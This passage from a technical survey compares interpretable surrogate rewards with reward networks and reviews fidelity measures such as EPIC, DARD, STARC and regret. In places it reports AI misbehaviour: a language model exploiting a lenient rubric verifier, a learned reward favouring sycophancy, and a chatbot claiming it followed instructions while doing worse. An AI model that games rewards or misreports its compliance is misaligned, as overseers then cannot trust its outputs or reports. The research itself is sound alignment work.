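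On Follow and Land, the trees that chose splits to minimise wrong preference predictions got the direction of preferences right more often than the networks did, but the agents trained on the trees' rewards did worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing preferences and producing a good policy are different problems. The trees' lead may come partly from the test, which used the comparisons they were grown on and measured the error their splits minimise. A tree also gives the same reward everywhere inside a leaf, so the agent gets no signal that it is approaching a better leaf.

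Bewley and colleagues closely read the best tree for Chase, which has 17 leaves. Like the true reward, it gives a low reward below an altitude of 50, and agents trained on it went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the lowest distance in any of the tree's tests is 43.3. The tree also uses features that play no part in the true reward. One leaf gets its value from a single step of a good flight, although the jet was far out of position at that step. Agents trained on this tree still did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, so the performance figures did not reveal these faults. Bewley and colleagues could compare the tree with the true reward, but someone without the true reward would have to know already that 43.3 was too far.

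### The tree the agent uses and the tree people read

Kalra and Brown trained soft trees directly on preferences in a single stage. Their CartPole tree had three tests and learned from 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips, but it missed the track limit. They drew each test as a heat map over position and angle, which made the omission visible.

When the cart started at the edge of the track, the network's slightly higher average came from a few unusual runs. The average of the middle half of the results was about 8 or 9 steps for agents trained on the network, the soft tree or the hardened tree, and 185 for agents trained on the true reward. From the usual starting point, agents trained on either tree scored 200 by this measure, so the misalignment did not show in their scores.

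Kalra and Brown's next test used images. The agent moved around a grid where each square showed a handwritten digit, and the reward was the digit's value. One grid was 5×5 with the digits 0 to 3, and the other was 10×10 with all ten digits. The smaller grid needed a tree with only three tests, and heat maps of its pixels showed recognisable strokes, such as the vertical bar of a 1. The researchers evaluated each tree in both its soft and its hardened form:

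| Grid | Measure | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3 | Share of the best possible return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–3 | Preferences predicted correctly | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| Digits 0–9 | Share of the best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Digits 0–9 | Preferences predicted correctly | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |

The leaves of these trees can output any value in a range. Trees whose leaves were limited to a fixed list of rewards earned only 71.7% and 79.6% of the best return, soft or hardened.

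The Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider were much harder. Each test in the tree was a small image-processing network, so nobody could read its weights. Kalra and Brown looked at the game frames that each test sent most firmly left and most firmly right. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks and showed no sign of recognising the moment the ball hits one. The Beam Rider tree gave a reward of 0 to frames in which the agent had just destroyed an enemy ship. The screen flashes yellow both then and when the agent loses a life, and the tree had apparently treated the two alike. Agents trained on this reward moved to one end of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on T-REX, a neural reward model, did the same, but its builders would have had to train an agent to discover the problem.

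This shows well what a readable reward can do, though it comes close to post-hoc explanation. A pair of extreme frames only roughly describes a test, so people could misread a test in an Atari tree much as they could misread a network.

The scores were also poor. Over the middle half of the results, as before, agents trained on the best tree scored 29 in Breakout against 49 for T-REX, and 95 in Beam Rider against 255. The best tree was soft in both games. Kalra and Brown suspect that hardened rewards are too sparse to learn from. They describe a tension between rewards that guide the agent closely and rewards that people can read.

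Training the agent on the soft tree and showing people the hardened one brings back the fidelity gap. Hardening is effectively distillation, because it derives a simpler model from a trained one to reproduce its outputs. On the ten-digit grid, the hardened tree predicted 9 percentage points fewer preferences correctly than the soft tree, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of the pairs.

The loss can be greater if each hardened test may use only one input. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes the usual method, which makes every test a strict yes-or-no, keeps only the input with the largest weight, and divides the threshold by that weight. For example, the CartPole test "0.5 × tilt + 0.4 × distance > 6" becomes "tilt > 12", which reverses the result for a pole tilted 11° on a cart 2.4 units out. The choice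 of input also depends on the units. If distance were measured in units ten times as large, its weight would be 4, and the method would keep distance and drop tilt.

Policy trees provide the evidence on how much this matters. *Natural Language Specification* cites earlier work in which hardening did not reduce performance. But in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), soft trees reached the maximum CartPole return of 500, and their hardened versions earned 128. Ordinary trees distilled from a neural policy did much better, earning 446 at depth 5 and 476 at depth 8. The paper's own method trains a hard tree directly by gradient descent, which avoids conversion, and it earned the full 500. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports major losses on several tasks from both hardening and distillation. Training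 hard trees directly removes the fidelity gap, but it doesn't guarantee performance. In a lunar landing task, the 2024 paper's directly trained tree earned −57, against 241 for a neural network.

### Formulas and programs

A formula can avoid some of this tension because it can be short enough to read while its output changes smoothly. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) searched for small expressions that turn an agent's observations into a reward at every step. The tasks already had a sparse objective, and the expressions were meant to help a neural policy reach it. Their rewards clearly outperformed a widely used neural method for discovering rewards in every environment they tested, including robot simulations and Atari games. They judged the formulas by how well agents learned from them, so the results give little evidence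 about whether such a search would recover what people want.

In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations as a weighted sum of features. The candidate features were the robot's state variables and products of up to three of them. They kept the candidates that best predicted how probable each demonstration was, then fitted the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The final rewards had between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 in the neural reward models they tested. Across four simulated robots, agents trained on the weighted sums achieved higher returns than agents trained with two neural methods, GAIL and AIRL. For a two-legged walker, the returns were 3,108 for the weighted sum, 1,856 for AIRL and 872 for GAIL, compared with 4,242 for the expert.

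Because each weight belongs to a visible feature, they could also edit one. Changing the weight on one state variable of a running robot raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17 or lowered it to 0.09, depending on the edit. The speeds varied a lot within each condition, so the edits shifted the behaviour but did not control it precisely.

Newer work uses language models to write the reward as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model expert demonstrations and random behaviour, and has it write Python functions that score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search then improves these functions. In each round, the language model rewrites a function after seeing its code and states it scored badly, and the search keeps the best candidates. For simulated robots, *GRACE* also trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's behaviour to the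 examples that should score low, and repeats this ten times. This lets the search correct loopholes that appear only once an agent optimises the reward. A robot task takes about 2,000 calls to the language model.

On a set of maze tasks, a single GRACE program covering all of them led to a 92% success rate, against 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. However, the comparison favors the program because it received the maze as a table of object codes, while GAIL's network received pictures. This fits Rudin's view that readable models do well when the inputs already have meaning.

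With enough data, neural rewards can still outperform readable ones. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of four robots, AIRL and GAIL with 200 demonstrations earned about 6,500, while agents trained on GRACE's programs earned 5,809 or 5,921, depending on the language model. Sapora and colleagues think language models struggle to reason about long arrays of numbers, and accept that neural networks are better suited to pixels.

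They also ran into the tension between guidance and simplicity. In a maze with two doors to open, the agent got stuck because a correct program gave it too little guidance. They asked the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path, and agents then learned the task. A reader of the new program has to work out which terms describe the goal and which only help the agent reach it.

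### Rewards made of written criteria

A readable reward for a chatbot needs readable inputs, which designers have to create. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this by making the reward depend on named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. People label only the concepts expected to be most informative.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into a far longer list of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that mattered in their experiments. A language model scored responses on each criterion and also ranked them with the constitution as a guide. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores, with weights fitted to the rankings.

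When Google's Gemma 3 12B supplied the scores and rankings, the researchers could see immediately that the fitted reward had a positive weight on sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. They replaced this weight with a penalty, and the trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

The fixed list of criteria also largely kept a bias out of the models. Gaebler and colleagues altered some of the preferences in a job-recommendation task to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with neural rewards picked up the stereotypes, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B the bias spread to film recommendations. Models trained on weighted sums barely changed. The list had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the sum could hardly learn the stereotype. But Gaebler and colleagues warn that training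 may exploit any behaviour missing from the list. Their own experiments gave the model little chance to exploit the reward, because they selected the best response from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied more optimization pressure. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to satisfy written criteria for medical and science questions. Another model, the verifier, decided whether each answer met each criterion, and three stronger models checked its verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward climbed steadily while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Among newly credited medical criteria, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the better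 verifier, judges who graded with the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who graded without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

Anyone can read the criteria and their weights, but the agent optimises the verifier's judgement of each criterion, and the verifier is still a neural network. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the answer met only some of them.

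## How is fidelity measured?

The earlier definition of fidelity, 1 minus the average loss between the surrogate *g* and the network *N*, does not specify which loss to use or which transitions to average over. Common choices range from comparing single rewards to comparing the behaviour that the rewards produce, and they can give very different results even on a problem with three states.

### Squared error and R²

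The simplest score is the mean squared error, the average of $(g - N)^2$ over a sample of transitions. Its size depends on the network's units, so builders often report R² instead:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (N_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (N_i - \bar N)^2}$$

An exact copy has an R² of 1. A surrogate that does only as well as always predicting the network's average reward has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R².

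*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that raw squared distance can mislead in both directions. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged but can produce a large distance. If a network's rewards all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a surrogate with every sign flipped has a mean squared error of at most 0.0004, although an agent trained on it would seek out whatever the network penalises most. If the rewards average zero, R² correctly gives the flipped surrogate a low score, −3, but gives the harmless doubled surrogate only 0. The squared correlation, sometimes also called R², is 1 for both.

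R² also depends heavily on which states are sampled. Suppose a CartPole network gives 1 to every upright state and 0 to every fallen one, and a surrogate is off by 0.1 everywhere. If half the sampled states are fallen, R² is 0.96. If 1% are fallen, the same surrogate has an R² of −0.01 because the network's rewards hardly vary. A builder should therefore report the squared error and the spread of the network's rewards alongside R².

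### A poor match with identical returns

Squared error and R² penalize every difference between two rewards, including differences that cannot change what an agent should do. Suppose a task has states 0, 1 and 2. From state 0 the agent can stay or move to 1, and from 1 it can go back or move to 2, which ends the episode. Entering state 2 gives a reward of 1. The surrogate has exactly this reward, while the network has the same reward with potential shaping, using potentials of 0, 5 and 0 for the three states and no discounting.

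| Transition | Surrogate (plain) | Network (shaped) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | −4 |

Over these four transitions, the correlation is about −0.44, the mean squared error is 18.75 and R² is −0.21. The network penalizes the step that finishes the task. Yet every finished episode from state 0 returns 1 under both rewards, so the two rank these episodes identically. Under the network, for example, the direct route returns 5 − 4 = 1, and an indirect route returns 0 + 5 − 5 + 5 − 4 = 1.

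The episodes have to finish. If a time limit cuts one off in state 1, its return is 5 under the network and 0 under the surrogate, and an agent could learn to wait there instead of reaching the end. With discounting and very long episodes this problem fades, because the weight on the last potential shrinks towards zero.

### Rankings and preferences

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each reward with its rank in the sample before computing the correlation, so a change of scale has no effect. On the three-state task it is still −0.26, because shaping changes how the transitions rank. It is therefore better to rank whole episodes by their returns than to rank single rewards.

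*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) tested one version of this, the correlation between the returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. Shaping doesn't affect this correlation if all episodes start and end in the same states. If they start in different states, shaping adds different amounts to their returns. In the three-state task, an episode that starts in state 1 and goes straight to the end returns 1 under the surrogate and −4 under the network. On a simple task where an agent moves along a line, this measure put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

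Preference agreement is the share of pairs that the surrogate and the network put in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a version that handles ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

*P* counts the pairs in the same order, *Q* counts the pairs in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied on only one side. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. In their example, a driving reward gives a safe trip 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, and a person probably would not. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient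 gives the pair they disagree on the same weight as the others, even though that pair matters most.

Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient to compare a reward with a person's rankings, which measures accuracy. They note that it can also compare two rewards, so an auditor can replace the person's rankings with the network's. They prove that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the two episodes in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. Their proof assumes episodes that never end. In short clips, shaping can also affect the coefficient through the last state. In the three-state task, under the Bradley-Terry model, the network's rewards give a 99.3% probability that the clip 0 → 1 is preferred to the clip 0 → 0, while the surrogate's rewards give 50%.

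The choice of episodes also affects the result. On a small grid with food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 episodes closely tracked those from 1,200. But they chose the 12 for variety, taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. If all the episodes come from one region, the measurement can miss disagreement elsewhere.

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Ou and colleagues argue that separate pairs are too coarse to tell a good reward model from a moderately good one. They start with a policy that imitates the episodes people rejected and improve it step by step towards the policy behind the episodes people preferred, which gives a ranked series of policies. They run each policy, add up the candidate reward, and use Spearman's correlation to check whether the returns rise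 along the series. The ranking depends on their assumption that the preferred episodes come from an optimal policy. An auditor doesn't need that assumption, because they can use the network to rank the policies. The series would still be useful because it includes middling behaviour that random and expert play would miss.

Even good agreement on preferences may not carry over to training, as Bewley and colleagues' flight-simulator trees showed.

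### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes the shaping before it compares the rewards. It turns each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are random draws from a chosen set of states and actions. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving state *s* by Φ(*s*), so subtracting the average reward for leaving *s* cancels it. Adding the average reward for leaving *s′* cancels Φ(*s′*) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

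$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one.

On the three-state task, EPIC needs a reward for all nine pairs of states, including jumps the agent cannot make. Suppose the surrogate also pays 1 for a jump from 0 to 2 and nothing for leaving state 2, and the network adds its shaping to these rewards. Averaged over the three possible destinations, the reward for leaving state 0 is 1/3 under the surrogate and 2 under the network. For state 1 the averages are 1/3 and −3, and over all nine pairs both average 2/9. The transition 0 → 1 then becomes

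- surrogate: 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 2/9 = −2/9
- network: 5 − 3 − 2 − 2/9 = −2/9

The other transitions also get the same values under both rewards, 4/9 for finishing the task and −2/9 for each of the remaining three. The correlation is therefore 1 and the distance is 0, although the raw correlation was −0.44.

A small EPIC distance also limits regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that follows the best policy for reward *B*, scored by reward *A*, loses at most

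$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

compared with the best policy for *A*. $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the typical size of *A*'s rewards, and *K* is the largest factor by which either policy visits a transition more often than the sample does. They suggest that someone could study one reward model with interpretability methods and get some guarantee about others that are close to it, which is what an auditor wants from a surrogate. The guarantee is weak at realistic distances, though. With γ = 0.99, rewards of about 1, *K* = 10 and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 800. If no reward goes beyond 1 or −1, no policy could lose more than 200 anyway.

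EPIC distances predicted agents' performance better than EPIC's bound guarantees. Gleave and colleagues trained reward networks for a task in which an agent steers around a wall to a goal, then trained agents on each network. The network learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and its agents earned −5.6, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents earned −27 and −31.

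The predictions depend on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward identical to the true one except for an even higher reward near a "mirage" state that agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on random play, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which both got round the wall and wandered off the path. Agents trained on this altered reward earned −30.

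*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) raises the opposite concern, that EPIC uses transitions that can never happen. EPIC draws its states independently, so objects can jump across the scene in a single step. A network's output on such transitions is arbitrary because it never trained on anything similar. On the three-state task, if the network gives 10 instead of 1 for the impossible jump from 0 to 2, the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.66, even though the rewards for all possible transitions are unchanged.

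Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

*S′* is now a state that can follow *s*, and *S″* is a state that can follow *s′*. Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a simulated robot arm. A network trained by regression produced agents that earned 82, as much as with the true reward, while a network trained on preferences produced agents that earned 33. Measured on random play, the preference network was closer to the true reward than the regression network by EPIC (0.165 against 0.182) but further from it by DARD (0.064 against 0.050). In another task, they wrote a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did as well as agents trained on the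 shaped true reward. Its EPIC distance was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0.

DARD still includes some impossible transitions. Its last term pairs a successor of *s* with a successor of *s′*, and for the step 0 → 1 this includes the jump from 0 to 2. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge these cases and found that their networks were not very sensitive to them. They also warn against using DARD when neighbouring transitions always have similar rewards, because it then mostly compares noise. This is a concern for reward trees because neighbouring transitions usually fall in the same leaf. If the network's reward changes smoothly, a tree that follows its overall trend will probably score badly.

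Whether impossible transitions should count depends on the audit. Gleave and colleagues include them because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in an environment where someone later uses the reward. An auditor who knows the environment will stay the same can reasonably leave them out.

Skalse and colleagues designed a whole family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC metrics. Each one standardises the reward, divides by its overall size, and measures how far apart the results are. One of their standard forms uses the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state *s* under a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random:

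$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

*S′* is drawn from the states that can follow the action. The result measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped rewards in the three-state task are 0, 4.5, −5 and −4. This formula turns both the plain and the shaped rewards into −0.06, 0.06, −0.21 and 0.21, which are positive for each step forward and negative for each failure to advance.

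Because the formula averages over next states, it also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible results of one action. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 in both, so switching between them changes no policy's expected return. EPIC and DARD treat these as different rewards. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives both lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret.

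The STARC paper tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments and calculated how well each measure correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the same way. The details of the calculation mattered a lot. Combining EPIC's standard form for rewards with a different way of scaling and comparing them gave a correlation of only 0.052.

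STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. On a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the real distance is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly but meant little on their own. An auditor could use such estimates to choose between surrogates but not to declare one faithful.

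Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, also object that estimating a value function can take about as much computing as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues say their metrics take little computing. The computing needed is probably tolerable for one network and a few surrogates, because each reward needs one value function for a policy that stays fixed.

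Nyanhongo and colleagues study cases where only some transitions have a recorded reward. On a 10×10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. EPIC's usual estimate divides by the expected number of transitions rather than the number present in the data. In a simulation with eight states, the standard form of one transition should have been the same for every shaped version of a reward, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds four more averages to the standard form, mostly over states that follow one another in the data, and consistently did better than EPIC and DARD when transitions were missing. An auditor who can query the network can fill such gaps, so this distance is mainly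 useful to someone who has only a log of past rewards.

### Regret

The measure closest to behaviour is the return lost by training on the surrogate. The builder trains one agent on *N* and another on *g*, and scores both by the network:

$$\text{regret} = G_N(\pi_N) - G_N(\pi_g)$$

$G_N(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the network's reward. Dividing by the difference in $G_N$ between $\pi_N$ and a random policy makes the result comparable across tasks, as in the scale Bewley and colleagues used.

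*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called best-response distance, and describes it as the weakest of its measures because two rewards need only agree on the best action. A measure can therefore track behaviour closely and still give little information about the reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, people prefer state A to B and B to C, but a learned reward prefers A to C and C to B. An agent goes to A under both rewards, so the regret is 0. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the worst state.

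They found a similar case on a grid where two rewards have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards favours a detour to avoid falling off a cliff. The regret is 0 when every move succeeds, while the EPIC distance is 0.27. Regret also depends on the starting states, as Kalra and Brown's CartPole agents showed when the cart began at the edge of the track.

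Regret can also be high with a perfect surrogate, because training sometimes fails. Repeating each run with several random seeds helps distinguish a failed run from a bad surrogate, though training takes a lot of compute. Training on the network and scoring by the surrogate is also worthwhile because it shows whether the surrogate undervalues behaviour that the network prefers.

### How researchers score policy surrogates

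Researchers who distil policies usually report two numbers. *Action agreement*, which plays a role similar to pointwise error, is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. *Return*, which plays a role similar to regret, is the reward the agent collects when the surrogate controls it. In *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) train formulas with a loss designed to preserve both performance and fidelity. They say that researchers have studied performance extensively and fidelity much less.

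Dahlin and colleagues reported both numbers for their MountainCar trees, and a third. They ran the tree and the network from each of 400 points on a grid of states and calculated the difference in returns. As ordinary trees grew from depth 2 to depth 9, action agreement rose steadily, but the error in returns barely changed and even increased slightly, so that error alone gave no reason to prefer the deeper trees.

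One evaluation measured agreement between the surrogate and the agent on a fine grid covering every combination of a car's position and speed, so states the car never reaches counted as much as common ones. *ReShap* instead collects the states its agents visit. These states better reflect how the agent behaves, but they can make agreement trivial. If a recording contains only one action, a surrogate that always outputs that action agrees with the agent every time.

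Action agreement also weights all mistakes equally. A tree that matches the network's action in 99% of CartPole states could still drop the pole in every episode if the other 1% are the states where the pole is about to fall. The equivalent risk for a reward surrogate is an error on a transition that determines which route is best.

### Choosing a measure for auditing or replacing

Critics often object that EPIC and its successors require a true reward, which is rarely available. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends these distances mainly for data sets that include one. Audits of distilled trees and formulas don't have this problem, because they use the network itself as the reference.

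A good audit report would start with a distance that ignores shaping, measured on a mixture of random play, expert play and the states that trained agents reach. It would then give the errors by region, calculated on the standardised rewards, to show where the tree or formula is unreliable. Regret is a useful check on whether these errors matter to an agent, but it should not be the main measure, because a surrogate can have no regret and still be wrong about everything except the best route.

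Chatbot reward models are simpler to audit when they score a single response to each prompt. With no later steps, shaping can only add an amount that depends on the prompt, and the auditor can remove it by subtracting the average score of several responses to that prompt. Otherwise, a surrogate could appear faithful just by predicting which prompts get high scores. Preference agreement on pairs of responses to the same prompt is also unaffected by this amount, but it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

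A surrogate meant to replace the network should be judged on accuracy, so the builder should test it on human comparisons it was not fitted to, then train an agent on it and have people judge the agent's behaviour. Regret computed from the network's rewards measures fidelity, so it can't substitute for these tests.

Distances that ignore shaping also don't measure how easily agents learn from a reward. In one of Wulfe and colleagues' tasks, dodging bouncing balls, agents trained on the true reward earned 9.6, and agents trained on a shaped copy earned 12.0. Both EPIC and DARD give this pair a distance of 0. That is correct for auditing a reward, but someone choosing a reward to train on would want to know about the difference.

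One score also can't reliably predict the others when someone replaces a chatbot's reward model. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small model to write criteria for judging responses. Further training made its preferences more accurate, but its criteria moved away from those that experts had written. Among the models they compared that judge two responses side by side, the one with the most accurate preferences produced a chatbot that claimed to have followed its instructions but did worse on a standard test of instruction-following than before training.

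## Where do the surrogate and the network disagree?

A fidelity score is an average over a sample, but an agent in training often settles in a few states that the sample hardly covered. No study appears to have mapped where a distilled tree or formula disagrees with its reward network. The evidence comes from physics, language models and hand-written rewards, along with some theory that applies directly.

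### Beyond the range of the sample

Suppose a network rewards a robot for speed. Nobody has recorded a speed above 2 metres per second, either to train the network or to fit the surrogates. In these invented numbers, a three-leaf tree and the formula *v*²/4 both match the network exactly at every recorded speed:

| Speed *v* (m/s) | Network | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
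| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (never recorded) | 7 | 1 | 25 |

The tree's last split is at 1.5, so it gives 1 to every higher speed. The formula grows with the square of the speed. The network continues in a straight line with the slope it had between 1 and 2. This is typical of ReLU networks, a common type whose output consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once it leaves the range of the training data. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues warn that the proof does not automatically cover smoother networks. A single unit of one smoother type, GELU, grows on one side and flattens on the other, but the whole GELU network they measured diverged on both sides.

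The tree gives no extra reward for going faster than 1.5 metres per second, but the network does, so an agent trained on the network will go as fast as it can. An auditor who read only the tree would conclude that speed above 1.5 has no effect on the network's reward, and would miss the network's most dangerous incentive. The formula is less accurate than the tree at 10 metres per second, where its reward is 18 too high and the tree's is 6 too low, but it does show that more speed always earns more reward.

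Each leaf is an average of sampled rewards, so a tree can never output more than the highest reward in its sample. This makes the tree conservative, which may suit a developer who wants to replace the network. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, see the same property as a weakness, and add that such leaves often give overconfident predictions when the inputs change. They give each leaf a small statistical model that can predict values beyond the observed range, which turns on for inputs outside the leaf's own data. Their trees extrapolate much better, but a reader can no longer read a leaf as a single number.

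Formulas that fit the sample well can behave differently outside it, and the sample may not show which one to pick. *Is the Machine Smarter than the Theorist* (2022) used symbolic regression on simulated particle collisions, with training data from only part of the input range. It compared four formulas of different lengths, and all fitted reasonably well inside that part. Only the two with the correct form, at complexities 13 and 15, also worked outside it. The shorter of these extrapolated better, although both did about equally well on the training range.

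An obvious remedy is to label extra inputs in the sparse regions. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) tried this on six data sets. They created new inputs by adding noise to the 10% of training points in the sparsest regions, labeled these with a trained "teacher" model, and trained a second model on the original and new data together. Formulas often improved, but the results depended heavily on the data set and the teacher. On one data set, labels from a formula chosen for low training error improved every model trained with them, while labels from a formula chosen to balance error against length more than doubled a neural network's error.

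In their setting, the teacher may be wrong outside its data. An auditor's surrogate doesn't have this problem, because the reward network's output is the correct label everywhere, however strange. But the surrogate's builder still has to guess which regions an agent will reach.

### A rare exception inside a leaf

Disagreement can also sit in the middle of the sample. Suppose a builder samples 1,000 states and fits a tree with three leaves:

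| Sampled states | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 199 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.99 |

The last two rows share a leaf, which outputs their average, (199 − 1)/200 = 0.99. The odd state might be a tray that a robot has brought to the right table upside down. The tree's squared errors total 3.98, and the squared deviations of the network's rewards from their mean total 200.2, so R² is about 0.98. The tree and the network put only 800 of the 499,500 pairs of states in opposite orders, or 0.16%.

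An agent that maximises the tree's reward treats all 200 states in the top leaf as equally good and goes to whichever is easiest to reach. Suppose the −1 state is 2 steps away, the nearest good state is 10 steps away, and the agent can stay in either one once it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward on the way, the return under the tree is 97.0 for the −1 state and 89.5 for the good one, so the agent goes to the −1 state. Under the network, the returns are −98.0 and 90.4, so the agent loses 188 out of a possible 200.

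Upside-down trays may also be easier to produce than upright ones. When a reward is meant to encourage care or effort, the states in a leaf that are easy to produce are likely to include those to which the network gives lower scores.

A fourth leaf that isolated the −1 state would fix the problem, but it would remove only 2% of the original variation, so a tree-growing method is unlikely to add it. Many tree builders also set a minimum number of samples per leaf to avoid fitting noise. With a minimum of five, the tree could at best group the −1 state with four good neighbours. That leaf would output 0.6, which is still far too high but low enough to send the agent elsewhere. But the split would remove only 0.4% of the variation, so pruning would probably undo it.

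The sample may also miss the state. If the state turns up once in every 1,000 draws on average, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time. The top leaf would then output exactly 1, R² would be 1, and the agent would behave the same way.

### How training finds the errors

Even small, random errors become a problem when an agent picks the state with the highest surrogate reward. Suppose 1,000 states all have a network reward of 0.5, and the surrogate's errors are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest surrogate reward among them will be about 0.82. An agent that seeks out this state has selected it for its error, so the surrogate overestimates the reward there even though it is right on average.

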